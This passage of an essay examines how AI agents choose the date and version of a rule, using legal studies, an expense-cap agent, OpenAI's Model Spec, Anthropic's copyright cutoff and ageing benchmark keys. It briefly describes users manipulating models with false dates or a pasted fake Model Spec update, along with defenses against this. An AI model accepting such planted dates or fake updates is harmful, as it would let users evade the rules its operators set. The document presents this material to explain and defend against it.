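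Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to older legal language and citation styles that the models have seen less often. If they are right, supplying an old text doesn't fully make up for a lack of familiarity with its period. Alternatively, GPT-5 may have already learned about well-known modern reversals and not depended entirely on the text. The study can't separate these explanations. It also tests reading more than choice of law, because the models had to report what a court had done, not decide which rule governed someone's dispute.

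### A guarantee from 2016

Even a model with no bad habits has to work out which date matters. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guarantee, which is a promise to pay another person's debt if that person doesn't. The guarantor made the promise in 2016, a new law took effect in 2021, and the court heard the dispute in 2023.

A date filter can find the law for 2016 or for 2023, but it must be given the reference date. Prior and colleagues' system takes the date from the question by matching patterns, which works when every date in the question leads to the same version of the law. Fan and colleagues' system uses a language model to find the dates in a query, but finding them doesn't establish which one is legally decisive.

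The choice can also depend on the issue, as with the Chinese delivery contract, so a single date for the whole file could be right for one issue and wrong for another. Suppose the borrower stopped paying in 2020 and the lender demanded the money from the guarantor in March 2021. If the parties disagree about whether the guarantee was valid, the decisive event is probably the promise in 2016. If they disagree about whether the lender demanded the money in time, some of the relevant facts came before the change and others after it.

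A developer could have the filter return every version that was valid on any date in the file. The model would then have to choose between the old law and the Code, and a habit of preferring the familiar law could lead it to choose the wrong one.

An agent can have the right event date and still pick the wrong law, because China's transitional rules let courts apply the Code to some earlier events. They can do so, for example, if the old law had no provision on the matter or if the new one better protects people's rights. If one of these exceptions covers the guarantee, a filter set to 2016 removes the provision that governs it. An agent should therefore read the transitional rules before it discards any version of the law.

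In the Thai test, Akarajaradwong and colleagues also assume that the correct version of the law is the one in force on the day of the decision. But in some of their cases, the court relied on a statute that lawmakers had repealed before it ruled, so the court must have used the law from an earlier date.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies varies what a model knows, what it is reminded of and which date it is given within the same set of cases. An experiment could do this by starting with the Chinese prompt, which contains only the facts and the claims, and adding one thing at a time:

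| Added to the prompt | If errors fall sharply, they came mainly from |
|---|---|
| The text of both versions, with their dates of validity | Not knowing the old law |
| A reminder to check the dates | Habit |
| The date of the decisive event | Trouble identifying that event |

Showing a model two dated versions of the law also hints that the date matters, so the researchers would need to test the additions together as well as separately. If a model with both texts in its prompt still applied the Code to old cases, and stopped only after a reminder, ignorance of the old law would be an unlikely explanation.

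A further test could use invented laws, which no model has seen, to separate a preference for new rules from a preference for familiar ones. Law students have already written amendments of this kind for LeKUBE. Someone could write two versions of such a rule, date one 2018 and the other 2023, and then swap the dates for half of the cases, much as Fang and colleagues put invented dates on unchanged passages. If models still chose the version dated 2023 for events in 2019, they would be favoring it because it was newer. If they chose correctly with the invented rules but kept applying the Civil Code to old cases, familiarity would be the better explanation.

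Both experiments would have to include cases that the new law governs. Otherwise, a model that always chose the older version would get a perfect score.

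## Whether the rule should fix its reference date or leave it to judgment

Rule writers can solve part of this problem by stating which date counts. If the hotel policy uses the date of the stay, the agent doesn't have to choose between the dates of the booking, the stay and the claim. Rule writers can instead let the agent judge which date makes sense.

Stating in the rule which date counts makes results consistent and easy to check. Two employees with the same bill get the same payment, and an auditor can confirm it by looking up one date. Without a stated date, an agent might use the booking date for one claim and the date of the stay for another, with a plausible reason each time. An employee who would gain from the booking date could also try to talk the agent into using it.

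A drafter who fixes the date has to choose it before seeing the cases. A policy that uses the check-in date works for single nights, but an employee who checks in on 30 June 2024 for a month would keep the old cap of 150 through most of July. Anyone who understood why the firm had lowered the cap would see that this was a mistake, yet an agent that followed the rule exactly would still pay up to the old cap.

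### Why OpenAI writes detailed rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, includes detailed instructions as well as broad goals. Written rules let outsiders tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or what the company intended, and they give evaluators something to measure. A model also has little context beyond the current conversation, so specific guidance makes its answers to similar requests more consistent.

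OpenAI argues that smarter models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle choices between competing values. This applies to reference dates too. The firm has to decide whether to protect employees who booked early, and a model can't work that out from the word "cap", however well it reasons.

But OpenAI doubts that explicit rules can ever cover everything that matters. It gives models lists of considerations to weigh in gray areas, and it expects skills such as communicating uncertainty to matter more as models act more independently.

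The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty that a model should take into account. In one example, a user asks about Paraguay's population. The approved answer comes from a web search and begins with the date of the estimate. An answer that presents the 2022 census figure as the current population counts as a violation, because the figure is probably out of date. So OpenAI expects the model to answer a present-tense question as of the date it is asked.

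OpenAI also specifies which version of an instruction applies. Within a conversation, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from a source with the same authority. A model must follow the version of the Model Spec it was trained on and ignore "any previous, later, or alternative versions". This prevents users from changing a model's behavior by pasting in an invented update. It also means a model should keep following an old version after OpenAI publishes a better one.

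OpenAI published a newer version on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this version clarified how models should handle false premises, which could include a wrong date from a user, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The summary of changes doesn't mention a rule for choosing reference dates.

### Poems first published before 1929

Anthropic's September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 lets the model judge when its training cutoff is relevant enough to mention, but sets a fixed year for copyright. Claude may reproduce song lyrics and poems "first published before 1929" and should decline to reproduce later ones.

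The year corresponds to a line in US copyright law that moves every January. For works published before 1978, US copyright lasts at most 95 years from publication and runs to the end of the calendar year. A poem published at any time in 1930 was therefore protected until 31 December 2025 at the latest, and anyone in the United States could copy it from 1 January 2026. In general, copyright in a work published in year *p* has expired by year *y* if

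*p* < *y* − 95

| Year of use | Calculation | Copyright has expired for works published |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2024 − 95 = 1929 | Before 1929 |
| 2026 | 2026 − 95 = 1931 | Before 1931 |
| 2027 | 2027 − 95 = 1932 | Before 1932 |

The line in the prompt matches the law as it stood in 2024. In 2026 it leads Claude to decline poems from 1929 and 1930 that Americans may freely copy, and from January 2027 it will do the same for poems from 1931. Anthropic doesn't explain the year in the prompt and may have chosen it to leave a safety margin.

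A formula would update automatically each year, but unlike a fixed year, it would depend on the model having the right current date. If a user persuaded the model that it was 2035, the formula would release everything published before 1940.

A formula can also become outdated if lawmakers change the numbers in it. Until 1998 the longest US term for these works was 75 years, so a program written that year with the formula *y* − 75 would have correctly given 1923 as the cutoff. Congress then added 20 years to the term, which kept the cutoff at 1923 until the end of 2018. By then the program would have given 1943 and wrongly treated two decades of protected work as public domain. A fixed rule of "before 1923" would have been correct the whole time.

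OpenAI's Model Spec uses a legal standard instead of a year or a formula. In one example, the model declines to provide the lyrics of a song "not in the public domain" (still under copyright). This wording never needs updating, and it can fit countries with different copyright terms. Britain and the European Union generally protect a poem for 70 years after the poet's death, so a 1925 poem by someone who died in 1965 is still protected there, although Anthropic's rule would allow it. However, the model needs correct information about the law, the country and the date, and an outsider can't easily check how it reached its answer.

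| Wording | What the model needs to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Before 1929" | When the work was first published | It becomes stricter than US law each January |
| "Before the current year minus 95" | The publication year and today's date | A false date or a new law gives the wrong line |
| "In the public domain" | The relevant law and all the facts it depends on | Models may reach different answers |

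For this purpose the fixed year seems a reasonable choice, because its errors are cautious and someone can update it once a year. The software that already inserts the current date into Anthropic's prompt could also calculate the year, so the line would stay current without the model doing the arithmetic.

The words "first published" matter as much as the year. Emily Dickinson died in 1886, but hundreds of her poems first appeared in a 1945 collection. A model that used the date of writing would reproduce them, whereas under Anthropic's wording it should decline. Anthropic gives the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria as one example of an acceptable text, but a later English translation would have its own publication date.

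For most requests, the wording makes no difference. Under all three versions, Shakespeare's sonnets are in the public domain and the lyrics of last year's hit songs are not. In the United States in 2026, "before 1929" and the formula give different answers only for works from 1929 and 1930.

### Who may set the date

A user who wants the lyrics of a 1950 song could claim that it dates from 1920. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to rely on its own knowledge of a work's date rather than the user's claim, and to decline if it isn't sure.

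This protects the rule against the people with the strongest reason to give a false date, but it disadvantages honest users who have better evidence than the model. Someone holding a songbook printed in 1912 knows that its songs are old enough, but a model whose training data barely included those songs would decline to reproduce them. The only harm in that case is that the user doesn't get the song, but in an expense system, an agent that relied on its memory over a dated receipt would cost employees money.

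The current date raises a similar problem, because the company that runs the model and the developer who builds on it may supply different ones. A developer ran into this in February 2026 and described it in the OpenAI developer forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer was testing an agent that reads search results from a particular day and picks the next suitable appointment date. The tests worked only if the model treated that day as today, so the developer told four models, "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06", and asked each for the date.

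| Model | Date given | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 February | OpenAI's system message gave this date and took priority |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 February | The instruction was unambiguous |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 February | The instruction set the date |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 February | No confusion reported |

The developer posted only one answer per model, and three of the four models may not have been given conflicting dates. The Gemini models' answers mentioned no second date. In a reply, another developer quoted what they took to be GPT-5.2's hidden system message, and it contained no date. So the post is good evidence that GPT-5 mini kept the platform's date, but weak evidence that GPT-5.2 would use the developer's date if the platform supplied a different one.

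Several reasons favor using the platform's date. It normally comes from a clock, while a developer may have typed a date into the instructions months ago and forgotten it. If the model accepted any date in the conversation, someone could use a false one to revive an expired discount or get past a deadline. GPT-5 mini's answer also fits a simple reading of the Model Spec, under which OpenAI's messages outrank the developer's.

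Developers, though, know what their software is for. They may need to replay a past decision, test a schedule or simulate next year's tax rules. The developer's request to "behave as though" it were another date also doesn't imply that the platform's clock is wrong. The model could obey both messages by accepting that it was really 12 February and still planning the appointment from 6 February. This seems the better reading of the request, since nothing in the messages the developer described prohibited a simulation.

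Supplying the actual date and the reference date separately would help. The platform can provide the actual date for logs, deadlines and security checks, and the developer can set a reference date for the task. A user could set the reference date for a question such as "What was the cap in March?", where no payment depends on the answer, but should have to show a receipt to claim money for a night in March.

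### A rule for the hotel claim

The hotel firm could give its agent the following rule:

1. **Decisive event:** Treat each night as a separate event. Its date is the night for which the hotel charges.
2. **Version:** Apply the cap that was valid on that date, according to the policy database at the time of payment.
3. **Today's date:** Take it from the expense system's clock, never from the employee or the model's memory. Use it for deadlines and records, not to choose the cap.
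4. **Transitional rule:** If the employee made a non-refundable booking before the firm announced a lower cap, apply the cap from the day of booking if it is higher.
5. **Missing date:** Calculate the payment under every cap that could apply. Pay the lowest result now. If another cap would give more, ask the employee for the date.
6. **Exceptions:** If these steps don't settle the claim, or the result seems clearly unfair, send it to the accounts manager with a proposed answer. Record the date and the version used.

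The first case is a three-night stay at 140 a night, on 29 June, 30 June and 1 July 2024, with a refundable booking. The cap is 150 for the two nights in June and 120 for the night in July. The agent pays 140 + 140 + 120 = 400, and the employee pays the other 20. Under a rule based on the check-in date, the agent would have paid all 420.

In the second case, an employee books a non-refundable room on 20 May for 10 July, again at 140. The firm announces the lower cap on 3 June. Two weeks later a client postpones a meeting, and the hotel lets the employee move the stay to 12 July at the same price. The fourth step applies if this is still the May booking but not if the change created a new one, and the drafter didn't foresee that question. The step exists to protect people who are committed to a price they accepted under the old cap. The employee is still committed to that price, so the agent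 should propose paying 140 and send the claim to the manager.

The third case is a receipt for 140 with no date. The employee joined the firm in February 2024 and files the claim on 5 August, so the cap was either 150 or 120. The agent pays 120 and asks for the date. When the employee sends a card statement for a night in May, the agent pays the other 20. Paying the lower amount first makes sense because it is easier for the firm to add money later than to recover an overpayment.

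The drafted rule settles the first and third cases without any judgment about dates. For the second, it leaves one narrow question to judgment and specifies who answers it. If such claims keep coming up, the firm can add a line about changed bookings. If the firm had left everything to the agent's judgment, it might never have noticed the gap.

The rule could still be a bad one. Its fourth step may be unfair, because it helps employees with non-refundable bookings but not those who would lose a large deposit by canceling. But writing the dates down lets employees see the firm's choice and object to it.

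### When nobody supplies the date

An agent that doesn't have a date it needs can ask for it, assume one and say so, or answer for each possible date. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for the missing information before asking.

Its examples are about places and teams, but they carry over to dates. If a user asks about colleges in "Rochester", the model should assume the city in New York, answer, and invite the user to correct it. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", which could mean a baseball or a football team, the model should ask which one or cover them all. When a user asks "What is the hotel cap?", the model can assume they mean today's cap and state the date, but to answer "Was I paid correctly for my trip?" it needs the date of the trip.

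A simple comparison shows when a question is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

*pL* > *c*

Suppose an agent without the fifth step assumes that the undated receipt is from before July, and there is a 30% chance that the assumption is wrong. A wrong assumption costs the firm 20, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If answering takes employee time worth 2, the agent should ask. If the question is about a drug dose, the possible loss is so large that the agent should ask even when it is almost certain. The agent's estimate of *p* may be poor, which is a reason to ask somewhat more often than the formula alone would require.

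Giving an answer for each date works well if there are only a few dates. The agent could tell the employee, "You get 140 if you stayed before July and 120 if you stayed later." The employee can then pick the right answer without asking again. With ten versions of the rule and three relevant events, the list would be too long to use.

Sometimes the agent can't ask anyone. If another program will read the output, OpenAI wants the model to return exactly the requested format and proceed despite some ambiguity. This is risky when the answer depends on a date, because an output of "120" doesn't show which date the agent assumed. The developer can prevent this by adding output fields for the reference date and whether the agent assumed it. A separate "date missing" result would let the software stop the payment.

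The agent doesn't need to ask if every possible date leads to the same result. For one night, the payment is the price or the cap, whichever is lower:

| Price | Cap of 100 (2023) | Cap of 150 (January–June 2024) | Cap of 120 (from July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 110 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 140 | 100 | 140 | 120 |

For a room at 90, the cap never affects the payment. At 110, the agent only has to determine whether the stay was in 2023 or 2024. At 140, it has to determine which of the three periods the night falls in.

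The agent has to check every version in the range, because checking only the first and last can miss a temporary change. If the firm had lowered the cap back to 100 in July 2024, the first and last versions would both give 100 for a room at 140, but an employee who stayed in March would be owed 140. The date may also matter for another part of the policy, since even a claim for 90 fails if the employee files it after the six-month deadline.

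### Changing one date at a time

A developer can test whether an agent follows the drafted rule by changing only one date in a claim. The original claim could be for a room that cost 140 for the night of 10 March 2024, with a refundable booking made on 1 February and the claim filed on 5 August. The correct payment for this claim is 140.

| Change | Correct payment | What a wrong result would suggest |
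|---|---|---|
| Night moved to 10 July | 120 | If the agent still pays 140, it may be ignoring the date of the stay |
| Booking moved to 20 December 2023 | 140 | If it pays 100, it is probably using the booking date |
| Claim filed on 20 June | 140 | If the payment changes, the filing date is affecting it |
| Model replaced by one with a later training cutoff | 140 | If the payment changes, the agent may be relying on memory |

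The last row is the least clear, because two models differ in much more than their cutoffs. The first three rows each isolate a single date, as long as the developer keeps the events in a possible order. If the developer moved the night to 10 September, it would come after the claim, and the agent should question the claim before calculating anything.

Pairs of dates on either side of a change are especially useful. An agent that pays 140 for 30 June and 120 for 1 July is applying the change on the right day. The developer should include cases under both the old and new caps and run each version several times, since models can give different answers to the same prompt.

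The tests should also vary whether the prompt reminds the agent to check the dates. Reminders alone greatly improved some models' choices between old and new Chinese law, so if every prompt includes one, the results won't show how the agent handles an ordinary claim.

All of this requires control over the supplied date. The developer in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* wanted to measure how well an agent schedules appointments. Because OpenAI's own date might also be in the prompt, a wrong appointment could mean either that the agent scheduled poorly or that it used OpenAI's date instead of the developer's. The developer asked OpenAI to let developers remove or replace the inserted date, so that prompts in tests would match those in real use.

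### Answer keys also go out of date

The correct answers used to score an agent can also change. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the world's most populous country. One test's answer key still listed China after India had overtaken it, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong.

The researchers examined five widely used tests of factual knowledge, released between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers change over time, then searched the web for the answers as of 19 July 2025. For each test they calculated

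drift = (changing questions whose key differs from the current answer) / (all changing questions)

They also measured how often each of eight models gave the current answer and the old key marked it wrong:

| Test | Drift | Correct current answers marked wrong, by model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
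| SelfAware | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

The percentages above are shares of the changing questions, which are a minority in every test. An anonymous reviewer calculated that outdated answers made up only 0.8% to 8.8% of each full test. Jiang and colleagues replied that their measures were meant to describe the changing questions, where models regularly lose points for correct answers. Both are right, the reviewer about the full tests and Jiang and colleagues about the changing questions. For GPT-4o mini, the outdated answer keys would lower the overall score by about 0.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. In a test made up entirely of rules that change over time, every question could be affected.

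The new answers contain errors too. People who checked a sample of 105 judged about 90% of the retrieved answers accurate, so some of the apparent drift probably comes from search errors. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate in the last column on four of the tests, and Qwen2.5 14B had the highest on the fifth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are affected more because they give more up-to-date answers. But the researchers had used these same two models to extract the "current" answers from web pages, which may have made the models' own answers more likely to match.

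BoolQ raises a different problem because it gives the model a passage to read before each question. Qwen2.5 7B matched the current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than the old key without the passages, but matched the old key 12.2 points more often with them. Whether this shift is a mistake depends on the reference date of the question, which the test doesn't specify. A reader asked to answer from a passage written in 2018 should give the 2018 answer, but the researchers treat the shift as outdated text pulling the model toward obsolete answers.

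The simplest remedy is to put the date in the question. "What was the hotel cap on 10 March 2024?" will have the same answer in 2030, unless someone finds an error in the record or the firm changes the cap retroactively. For questions about the present, the answer key should store each answer with the period when it was valid and the date someone last checked it. A grading program can then select the answer for the day of the test.

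Keeping such an answer key current costs little. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 to look up new answers to 798 questions, about six cents each. But roughly one answer in ten was wrong, so a person would still have to check the changes before anyone used them to grade a model.

Tests of how well models follow their developers' rules have the same problem. OpenAI publishes a chart showing that successive models comply better with its Model Spec, and acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer policies. An evaluator should test an old model against the version of the rules it was trained on to find out whether it learned them, and against the current version to decide whether to keep using it.
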